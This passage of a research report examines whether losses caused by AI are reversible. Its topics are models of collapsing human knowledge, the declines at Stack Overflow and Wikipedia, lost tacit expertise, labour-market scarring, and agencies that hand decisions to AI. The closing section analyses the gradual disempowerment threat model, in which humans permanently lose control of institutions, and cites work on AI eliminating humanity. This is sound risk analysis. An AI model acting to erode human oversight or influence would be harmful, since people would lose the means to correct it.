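where n is the number of people who pool what they learn, e is the effort each of them makes, and λ is the general knowledge gained per unit of effort. The last term, Σ², measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less useful. If Σ² = 0.25 and X = 2, knowledge stays at 2 as long as effort adds 2 each period. If effort adds only 1, X falls to about 1.7 in the next period.

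General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, and effort maintains general knowledge, so the two reinforce each other. The strength of this feedback depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its benefit falls by 1%. Collapse can be a stable state only if this elasticity is above 4. When general knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the benefit of effort is proportional to √X. If X falls to a quarter, the effort needed falls to a sixteenth and the benefit halves. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than the sixteenth needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to 1/64, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling.

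If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge has one stable level, which falls gradually as AI improves. If it is above 4, zero knowledge is a stable state, and there is also a high stable level as long as AI is not too accurate. An unstable boundary separates these two states. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the boundary rises, so knowledge collapses from a wider range of starting levels. At a critical accuracy, the high level and the boundary meet in a fold bifurcation, and beyond that accuracy knowledge declines towards zero from any starting level.

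The table gives an example with Σ² = 0.25 and an elasticity of 5. An AI accuracy of 1 would equal the accuracy of what people know about their own case before making any effort. The value of n is just large enough for X to settle at 2 without AI.

| AI accuracy | Boundary (X) | High stable level (X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | None | None |

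Zero knowledge is stable at every level of AI accuracy, so if a community's knowledge falls far enough, no change in AI accuracy will bring it back. Even removing AI altogether would help only if X were still above 0.03. But if everyone stopped learning at once, X would still take more than 130 periods to fall that far in this example, which would leave plenty of time to reverse course. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has estimated the model's parameters from data.

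Pooling knowledge more widely lowers the boundary and raises the critical accuracy, with diminishing returns. For large communities, each tenfold increase in n raises the critical accuracy by about the same amount. AI might improve the pooling itself. In the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, but an AI trained on people's beliefs can worsen it if it updates too quickly.

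### Is the collapse plausible?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that whether the model predicts the destruction of human knowledge depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They were responding to popular summaries that claimed the model guarantees this outcome. They expect the elasticity to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, liability and reputations give them reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about minimum years of medical training. They also show that the cutoff of 4 can change. If contributions to general knowledge grow only with the square root of effort, collapse requires an elasticity above 8. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which professions would be at risk than for forecasting what will happen to society.

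Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can create general knowledge, as when it predicts the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues cover this in an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. Zero is then no longer a steady state, though knowledge may still settle at a low level. Even a small independent source of knowledge can make an otherwise irreversible decline reversible. In the example above, suppose AI contributes a twentieth of what people contribute at the high level. X would then stay at about 0.58 even if people stopped learning. That is well above 0.03, so knowledge would recover if people went back to working without AI.

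AI can already be such a source where a computer can check its answers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite, among other examples, a system that discovered faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and systems that write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Most professions have no such automatic check. Where checking is slow or expensive, Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI-generated material to repeat what is already known.

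### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

People may also use the effort AI saves them to work on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism would fail if this work systematically added to public knowledge. Most of the evidence so far comes from websites where people share knowledge for free.

Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% relative to similar sites within six months of ChatGPT's release (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, 2024). The decline continued. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites an unofficial count in which new questions fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024.

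AI is probably a major cause, because the questions that disappeared are the kind it answers well. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that easy questions declined mainly in topics on which AI had plenty of training data. Over three years, advanced questions rose from 15% to 54% of all questions about the programming language Python.

The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%, but their number rose only if the total number of Python questions fell by less than about 72%. If Python questions fell as much as questions on the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell too.

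*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that established answerers posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release, while people who had mostly asked questions began to answer more. The second group's answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

Reddit, a site with discussion groups on thousands of subjects, shows no such decline. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 groups that give practical advice with 90 hobby groups. Posts in the advice groups rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby groups in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects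 as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of group were already growing or shrinking at different rates. These differences are a good reason to distrust small estimates that lack a suitable comparison group, but they are less convincing as an explanation for a 76.5% fall on Stack Overflow.

Public questions can decline without a loss of knowledge, because programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats or on their company's internal pages. Researchers cannot tell from a count of public posts whether the reasoning has moved or stopped. They would need access to private records or direct tests of what programmers know. Reasoning that has moved may still be lost to outsiders, who cannot search private chats. But many easy questions were probably close to duplicates of earlier ones, so losing them may do little harm.

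The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles, but the evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier and attributed the fall to AI and AI search summaries. Losing readers affects the stock of knowledge mainly if Wikipedia then loses editors. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a model to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release and inferred that AI additions had risen while human contributions had declined. None of these studies could observe how Wikipedia would respond if AI were withdrawn, because AI remained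 available throughout.

### Who trains the next experts

In the model of collapse, everyone is alike and makes decisions for only one period. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real communities include older experts who pass on knowledge for the sake of their successors or their own reputation. AI does not remove these motives. The experts' contribution would work like the AI-generated knowledge in the extension, so zero shared knowledge would no longer be a steady state. But older experts were once novices, so this protection lasts only if each generation trains the next.

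*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automation could interfere with that training. Much expertise is tacit, meaning people cannot fully write it down, and novices learn it by working alongside an expert. In the model, each novice reaches exactly the mentor's skill level. The best experts train several novices each, so good practice spreads and output grows by a factor of n^θ per generation. Here n is the number of novices each expert needs, and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

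In Ide's worked example, n is 1.7 and θ is 0.5, so output grows by about 30% per generation. Machines then take over some entry-level tasks, and n falls to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because the machines are more productive and the displaced novices go to work for other experts. But those experts are less skilled, so the novices learn less and later become worse mentors. Growth falls to about 10% per generation, and after three generations output is slightly lower than it would have been without the machines. Ide's discount factor implies that a generation lasts about ten years, so this would take about 30 years.

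The number of entry-level jobs does not change in this example, so employment figures alone would not reveal the problem. Novices would pay the best experts for training, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their skills, because a lender could not seize them. They can offer only their labour in exchange, and the machines have made it less valuable.

If people abandoned the machines after three generations, growth would return to 30% at once, but the lost training would leave output permanently about 41% below the path it would have followed without the machines. This is path dependence without a second stable state, because the growth rate recovers.

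Automation can also improve training. If it saves experts enough time to supervise more projects, they may take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm training. Some studies find that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors, but Ide notes that the evidence does not yet show where those juniors go instead or whom they learn from. There is better evidence that mentors matter, including a study by Emanuel and colleagues, cited by Ide, in which young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

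### How reversible past losses were

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers relied heavily on judgement acquired from tests and older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Part of their evidence is that later nuclear powers needed years to build a bomb even when they had detailed information. The Soviet Union, for example, obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb from spies in 1945 but did not test its own until 1949. But a uranium shortage also delayed the Soviet project, so a lack of this tacit knowledge can't explain all four years.

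The United States later had to recover some of this expertise. Until 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a classified material code-named Fogbank for the W76 warhead. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had spent $69 million to solve the resulting production problems, which had delayed the programme by at least a year. The material was back in production in 2008.

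The original workers could not have explained everything even if they had stayed, because nobody knew that the final product depended on an impurity in one ingredient. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the old process had left this impurity in, and the modern process removed it. Engineers worked out the cause partly by studying the historical records. The loss of Fogbank was therefore reversible, but recovery took about eight years and had the backing of a government that badly needed the material. A profession with less money, or with no old products to compare with, might take longer to recover lost knowledge or never try.

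Tasmania may be a case of a much longer loss. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and when Europeans arrived their toolkit was much simpler than those on the mainland. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this by the small number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these lucky improvements. Average skill rises only if the population exceeds

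N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

where α is the typical loss in copying and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 8 times β, a skill needs about 1,700 people to survive. If α is 9 times β, it needs about 4,600, slightly more than the roughly 4,000 people who Henrich estimated lived in Tasmania. An isolated population can therefore lose its hardest skills and keep the easier ones.

Critics dispute both the model and the history. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the environment explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that neither archaeological nor ethnographic evidence supports a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because getting seals and other foods was a better use of their time.

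Even if Henrich is right, his equation does not produce hysteresis. Skill declines when the population is below N* and improves when it is above N*, so reconnecting the island to a larger population would have allowed the lost skills to develop again, however slowly. British colonisation began in 1803 and devastated Tasmanian society, so archaeologists cannot study whether the skills would have recovered.

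## Labour market hysteresis and lasting harm to displaced workers

People who lose a job often earn less for years afterwards, and some never return to work. Economists call this lasting harm *scarring*. They use "hysteresis" for a related effect on whole labour markets, in which a temporary fall in employment lowers employment for good. Unlike the change in Lake Veluwe, most of what economists call hysteresis involves no threshold and no second stable state.

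### What economists mean by hysteresis

The term "hysteresis" became common in economics in the 1980s, when unemployment in Western Europe rose and did not come back down. In Britain it averaged 2.8% in the early 1970s and reached 12% in 1985. In the United States it peaked at 9.7% in 1982 but was back to 7.3% three years later. Most economists believed that each economy had a "natural" rate of unemployment to which it returned after a shock. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, proposed instead that a rise in unemployment could raise the natural rate itself.

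They divide workers into *insiders*, who have jobs and bargain over wages, and *outsiders*, who want jobs but have no say in wages. Suppose a firm employs 100 insiders, who bargain for the highest wage at which the firm will probably keep them all. An unexpected slump forces the firm to dismiss five. When demand recovers, the firm could afford to rehire those five at the old wage. But the remaining 95 care only about their own jobs, so they ask for a higher wage, at which the firm wants only 95 workers. Employment stays at 95 until the next unexpected shock.

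Apart from a steady drift, employment in this model changes according to

n(t) = n(t − 1) + e(t)

where n is employment (in logarithms) and e is the surprise in that period. Nothing pulls employment back towards an earlier level, so each surprise has a permanent effect. Blanchard and Summers call this hysteresis in the strict sense. They also use the word more loosely for cases in which most of a shock, but not all of it, survives from one year to the next.

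The looser sense of hysteresis is what ecologists would call slow recovery, or persistence. Using about a century of data for each country, Blanchard and Summers estimated that 90% of a shock to American unemployment survives each year, compared with 93% in Britain. At those rates, half of a shock is gone after about 6.6 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9) in the United States and 9.6 years in Britain. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so even a century of British data isn't enough to distinguish a slow recovery from none.

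The table compares three systems in which a brief shock has cut employment from 100 to 95.

| System | Employment after 7 years | Employment after 20 years | What brings it back to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, with 90% surviving each year | 97.6 | 99.4 | Time |
| Wage bargaining by insiders | 95 | 95 | A good surprise of the same size |
| Stable states at 100 and 90, with a boundary at 96 | Between 95 and 90 | About 90 | A push from 90 to above 96 |

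In the insider model, every level of employment is an equilibrium, so there is no threshold to cross. Something like a threshold appears if people remain insiders for a while after losing their jobs. A short slump then does no lasting damage, because the group still considers the dismissed workers when it decides what wage to ask for. A long slump turns them into outsiders, and employment stays low. Blanchard and Summers think this version fits the historical record better, because unemployment stayed near one level for many years and then moved to another. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the data whether high unemployment or something else caused those moves.

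Some models of the labour market have several stable states. In 1982 the economist Peter Diamond imagined an island where people pick coconuts but may eat only those they get from someone else in a swap. The more people are carrying coconuts, the easier it is to find a trading partner, and the taller the trees worth climbing. A busy economy and an idle one can therefore both sustain themselves under the same conditions. Diamond and Drew Fudenberg showed in 1989 that the same starting point can lead to either state, depending on whether people are optimistic.

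### How a temporary loss of jobs could last

Bargaining by insiders matters most where unions are strong, but a slump can have lasting effects in other ways. For example, unemployed workers can lose skills through lack of practice. Per-Anders Edin and Magnus Gustavsson reported in 2008 that Swedish adults who spent a year out of work fell about five percentiles in a test of practical reading and number skills, relative to those who had kept working.

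Employers may also treat a long period of unemployment as a sign that something is wrong with an applicant. Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo tested this by sending about 12,000 invented CVs to American employers and varying the length of unemployment at random. Employers called back fewer applicants as the length of unemployment increased, with most of the decline in the first eight months. Actual loss of skills cannot explain this, because the applicants did not exist. The effect was weaker in cities with high unemployment, where a long gap is less informative about the applicant. Henry Farber and colleagues found no such effect in a similar experiment with college-educated women, so it may not apply to everyone.

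In *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), Blanchard and Summers describe how long-term unemployment could affect the whole labour market. People who have been out of work for a long time put much less downward pressure on wages than the newly unemployed do, so wages can stay too high for firms to hire more people, even though many want jobs.

Others stop looking for work and retire early, go back to education or claim disability benefits. Official statistics no longer count them as unemployed, which makes a recovery look more complete than it is. Early retirement is also harder to explain than it first appears. Blanchard and Summers ask why people would retire for good in response to a temporary slump.

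They doubt that lost investment explains much. In theory, firms that build fewer factories in a slump need fewer workers later. But many countries reached full employment after the Second World War even though it had greatly reduced their civilian capital.

A whole town may also decline. When a large employer closes, shops lose customers and some close too. House prices fall, so owners who want to move elsewhere can no longer afford to. This is a reinforcing feedback, but the town tips only if each lost job eventually leads to the loss of more than one other.

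### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Scarring is hard to measure because people who lose their jobs may differ from those who keep them, a problem called *selection*. If a firm dismisses its least productive employees, they would probably have earned less than their colleagues in later years even if they had stayed.

In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to reduce the bias that arises if firms dismiss their least able workers. They studied people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left while it was cutting its workforce by 30% or more. A firm that dismisses so many people cannot be choosing only its worst workers. The researchers compared each worker's earnings with that worker's own earlier earnings, to remove the effect of fixed differences in ability, and compared the changes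 with those of long-serving workers who had kept their jobs, to allow for the state of the economy. Earnings began to fall about three years before people left, and six years afterwards they were still about 25% lower than they would otherwise have been.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter extended this approach in 2011, using US Social Security records up to 2008. They added up workers' losses over 20 years, discounting later losses at 5% a year. Men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings. Those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because firms that shed workers in good times may differ from those that do so in bad times.

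The choice of comparison group can make these losses look larger. Many studies compare displaced workers with people who stay employed throughout, but some displaced workers would have lost their jobs later anyway. Pawel Krolikowski showed in 2018 that no longer requiring the comparison group to stay employed cut the estimated long-run loss in one American household survey from 25% to 5%. The size of the lasting loss is therefore less certain than the most famous estimates suggest.

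Job loss can also damage health. Sullivan and von Wachter found in 2009 that among Pennsylvania men who had worked for the same employer for years, the death rate rose by 50% to 100% in the year after they lost their jobs. The effect then faded, but the rate was still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later.

The best historical comparison for AI may be the automation of telephone switching, which James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied. Operators connected calls by hand, one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Because cities made the change in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just automated with cities that had not.

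Women who were telephone operators when their city automated its exchanges were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or have no job ten years later. Young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as before, because growth in office and service work made up for the lost jobs. The harm to the original operators would not have shown up in total employment, and a study that followed only them could have given the false impression that women's employment had collapsed.

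### Places and whole economies

Researchers have found the same difference between people and places in areas that lost factories to Chinese competition. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets whose industries faced different amounts of new Chinese competition. Some of the growth in imports from China could have reflected changes in American demand, so they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China. More exposed areas lost more manufacturing jobs, and fewer of their residents had any job.

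Import growth levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the share of residents in work was still lower in these areas in 2019. In a 2025 study with two co-authors, they tracked individual workers as well as places. The number of jobs in the exposed areas had more than recovered, mostly because new workers, many too young to work when the shock began, had taken service jobs. Few former factory workers had moved into these jobs. The shock had also reduced migration into and out of the areas, whereas economists had expected people to leave.

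These lasting losses don't test for hysteresis, because the driver, Chinese imports, never fell back to its 1990s level. Import growth slowed, but a factory town could have stayed poor simply because the competition was still there.

The recession of 2007–2009 comes closer to such a test because it ended. Danny Yagan (2019) used tax records to compare Americans who had similar ages, earnings and industries before the recession but lived in areas that it hit to different degrees, and he followed them even if they moved. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, people were about 0.3 percentage points less likely to be working in 2015, when unemployment rates suggested that the recession was over. This is good evidence of a lasting effect, but six years is too short to show whether the effect was permanent, because even a shock that fades by 10% a year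 takes 6.6 years to halve.

Valerie Cerra, Antonio Fatás and Sweta Saxena reviewed evidence that a country's output often does not return to its earlier trend after a recession. They argue that economists should not treat recessions as temporary departures from a trend that recessions do not affect. But if firms cut spending because they correctly foresee slower growth, the resulting recession will precede a lower trend without causing it. Cross-country data alone are rarely enough to distinguish these two explanations.

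Strong demand for labour has reversed some apparently permanent losses. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in work fell from about 80% in 2007 to 75% by the end of 2009. It returned to about 80% in 2019, after a decade of growth, and recovered from its pandemic fall in about three years. British unemployment, which seemed stuck at 12% in 1985, was below 5% twenty years later, although changes in labour law and weaker unions may also have helped.

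A strong labour market can also have lasting effects. The Second World War drew many American women into paid work. Blanchard and Summers cite research finding that, in 1950, women who had been old enough to work during the war were more likely to be in the labour force than pre-war trends predicted, while very young women were less likely. The temporary wartime demand for women's labour seems to have had a permanent effect.

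These recoveries are strong evidence that labour markets do not usually get stuck after a slump. They are weaker evidence about scarring, because a national employment rate can recover when younger people take the new jobs, even if displaced workers remain out of work.

### AI and employment so far

AI has not yet caused a large rise in unemployment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million over the year. If some of those who left were discouraged workers, the unemployment rate excludes the people in whom economists would look for hysteresis. But retirement and lower immigration would also shrink the labour force.

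Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. By comparison, a government survey counted 7.4 million Americans who lost their jobs for all economic reasons between 2023 and 2025, or around 200,000 a month. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI reached a monthly record of 38,579 in May 2026 but were down to 1,265 in October.

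Such counts depend on what companies choose to announce. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may quietly stop replacing people who leave. Goldman's own model, which does not rely on announcements, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

The best-known evidence that AI has affected hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. The August 2026 revision finds no widespread loss of jobs. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

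*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, reports that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of young people in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The gap of about a fifth therefore does not mean that a fifth of exposed young workers lost their jobs. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It was concentrated in work that AI tends to do by itself, and in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice.

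The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same objection about timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effects.

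Studies of firms that use AI disagree about whether AI is responsible for reduced hiring of junior workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that American firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study with a similar result for firms whose work is highly exposed to AI.

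In Denmark, by contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made no detectable difference to either, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment had also declined in Denmark's exposed occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

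This is the most serious evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because it separates exposure to AI from actual use. But a comparison between workplaces would miss an effect that reached all of them equally, for example if firms without chatbots also stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

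Even if AI is responsible, fewer entry-level jobs need not mean permanent harm. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz studied Canadians who graduated during recessions. A typical recession cut their initial earnings by about 9%, but half of this loss disappeared within five years and all of it within ten, so the harm was persistent but not an example of hysteresis. The graduates recovered partly by moving to better employers once firms were hiring again, which would not help today's graduates if AI permanently reduced entry-level hiring. A long gap in hiring could also prevent a profession from training its next experts, even if those young people did well elsewhere.

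### A simulated tipping point

A labour market might tip if job losses reduced spending and lower spending then caused more job losses. *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* describes this feedback in words. Workers who lose skilled jobs to AI compete for less skilled ones, which lowers wages. Households then buy less, so even firms that do not use AI need fewer workers.

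*Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (2025) simulates this idea for Australia. An earlier version, *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024), sets out the equations. The driver in the model is the yearly growth in capital, such as machines and software, per hour of work. More capital per hour leaves more people unemployed or with too few hours, which lowers incomes. It also raises productivity, which lowers prices for half of what people buy. The model calculates consumption as income per person divided by prices.

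Capital per hour has grown by 1.8% a year in Australia since 1995. The table shows how the outcomes in 2050 would differ if AI raised that rate.

| Yearly growth in capital per hour | People unemployed or short of hours | Disposable income per person | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +38% | −13% | −7% |
| 7% | +100% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | +138% | −32% | −28% |

The model's chain of effects ends with consumption. No equation links lower consumption back to jobs, so the model leaves out the reinforcing feedback that is supposed to cause the tipping point. Occhipinti and colleagues list feedback loops between economic and social conditions as a subject for future research.

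Their "threshold" is also a break-even line rather than a tipping point in the ecologists' sense. They ran the model with 900 combinations of capital growth and job creation, and marked where consumption would fall below the path it would follow under 1.8% growth. Just beyond the line, consumption is slightly below that path, and nothing in the model then pushes it further down. They also did not test whether the economy would recover if capital growth slowed again. In the equations as printed, the rate at which people become unemployed or short of hours can rise but never fall, so part of the irreversibility is an assumption.

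The other assumptions matter too. Occhipinti and colleagues call 7% annual growth in capital per hour "moderate", but it is almost four times the historical rate and would multiply capital per hour by about six by 2050. They estimated its effects by extending curves far beyond past experience. Even when capital grows at its usual rate, the model predicts a steady increase in the share of people who are unemployed or short of hours. The actual share was lower in 2023 than in the mid-1990s, after nearly three decades of such growth.

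One widely quoted result is that Australia would need to create jobs at 10.8 times the current rate to protect consumption if capital per hour grew by 11% a year. The current rate in the model is very low, with only about 31,000 people a year moving out of unemployment or short hours in a labour force of 14.6 million. At 10.8 times that rate, about 330,000 people would move each year, or 2.3% of the labour force. That would be hard to sustain for decades, but it is much less extreme than the multiple makes it sound.

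Even if job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses, this feedback would not necessarily produce a tipping point. Suppose each lost job reduces spending by enough to cost another 0.4 jobs. If AI eliminates 100 jobs, another 40 follow, then 16, and so on, until the total levels off at about 167. Losses would continue without levelling off only if each lost job cost at least one more. Unemployment benefits, lower interest rates and investment by firms that profit from AI all weaken the feedback. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that American construction work linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its usual trend would suggest, although this work ends when the buildings are finished.

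### What earlier job losses suggest about AI

Displaced workers can suffer lasting harm, or scarring, without a tipping point, and there are early signs of such harm. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei of people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger people.

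Mei compared people who had lost jobs exposed to AI with other people who had lost jobs, so these figures measure only the extra harm of losing an exposed job. They do not establish that AI caused the job losses. An accountant's job is exposed, for example, but she may have lost it because her employer closed after losing its biggest client.

Mei found differences of similar size among workers who had lost their jobs to earlier technologies since 1979. In the ten years after displacement, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as the others. Workers like these hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, which is some reason to expect less lasting harm.

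The timing of layoffs may matter more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman expects AI to displace about that share of workers and finds that firms have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, many people will lose their jobs in downturns, when the lasting cost is about twice as high on Davis and von Wachter's figures.

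It's also uncertain how well earlier shocks predict the effects of AI. Telephone operators who lost their jobs could look for office work, but AI may reduce demand for several kinds of office work at once. But AI could also help people enter unfamiliar occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and that users who changed had earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who choose to change jobs may do better than people who have to, so this result may not apply to workers displaced by AI.

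Past evidence gives good reason to expect that some people who lose long-held jobs to AI will earn less for many years. Jacobson and colleagues followed workers for six years after they lost their jobs, and Davis and von Wachter followed them for twenty, so comparable estimates of lost earnings for people who lost their jobs in 2025 will not exist until 2031 and 2045, respectively.

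## Whether institutions can take back decisions given to AI

A public agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI may harm their careers for years and may also lose the ability to do their work. To take the decisions back, it would need people who can do the work, records they can read, the legal authority to decide, money for the change, and a workload they can handle. The agency can lose any of these while the AI is running well.

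### How the means of return erode

Suppose an agency has 40 caseworkers who each decide 25 benefit claims a week, or 1,000 in total. It hands the decisions to AI and keeps five caseworkers to check a sample. Applying becomes so quick that 5,000 claims a week arrive, and deciding them without the AI would take 200 caseworkers. If each experienced caseworker can train two others a year, and each trainee can do the same the year after, the original 40 could have grown to 200 in two years. Starting from five takes four years. If those five leave too, the agency must look for experts elsewhere.

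Records can deteriorate less visibly. A caseworker's notes usually give reasons, whereas an automated system may store only a score, or logs that only the supplier can interpret. Officials then can't easily find past mistakes or use old cases to train new staff. Their legal authority can also shrink, for example if a new law sets deadlines that only a machine can meet. The money saved soon goes to other services, which will resist giving it back. Sunk costs and dependence on one supplier also make it harder to take decisions back.

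Some of these losses also encourage further delegation. With fewer skilled staff and more claims, human decisions become slower and worse, so the agency has more reason to give AI the next task. Unreadable records have a similar effect if officials need AI to explain what AI decided. A lost budget mostly makes it expensive to return to human decisions, which is lock-in without a reinforcing feedback. As with individual skill, the feedback produces two stable states only if it outweighs the damping from complaints, court cases and the consequences of errors.

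### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from single agencies to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over governments, economies and culture even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A government needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and officials who apply the law with some discretion. If AI did most of this work, the government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely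 on AI to know what laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

Several steps in this argument involve feedback. People who expect AI to take over a task invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for rules that let them replace more. Attempts to fix one problem can worsen another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic power over them while depending less on their taxes. These feedbacks are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues did not measure how strong they are.

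Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible" depends on a further argument. Strikes, protests and votes work partly because institutions need the people taking part, so people who were no longer needed would lose both their influence and the means of correcting the situation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that delegation erodes human capacity, which leaves people unable to contest decisions and makes the loss irreversible. But lost capacity can sometimes be recovered, as the recovery of Fogbank showed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which dependence and temporary delegation do not count as permanent disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open question and believe people can still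 intervene.

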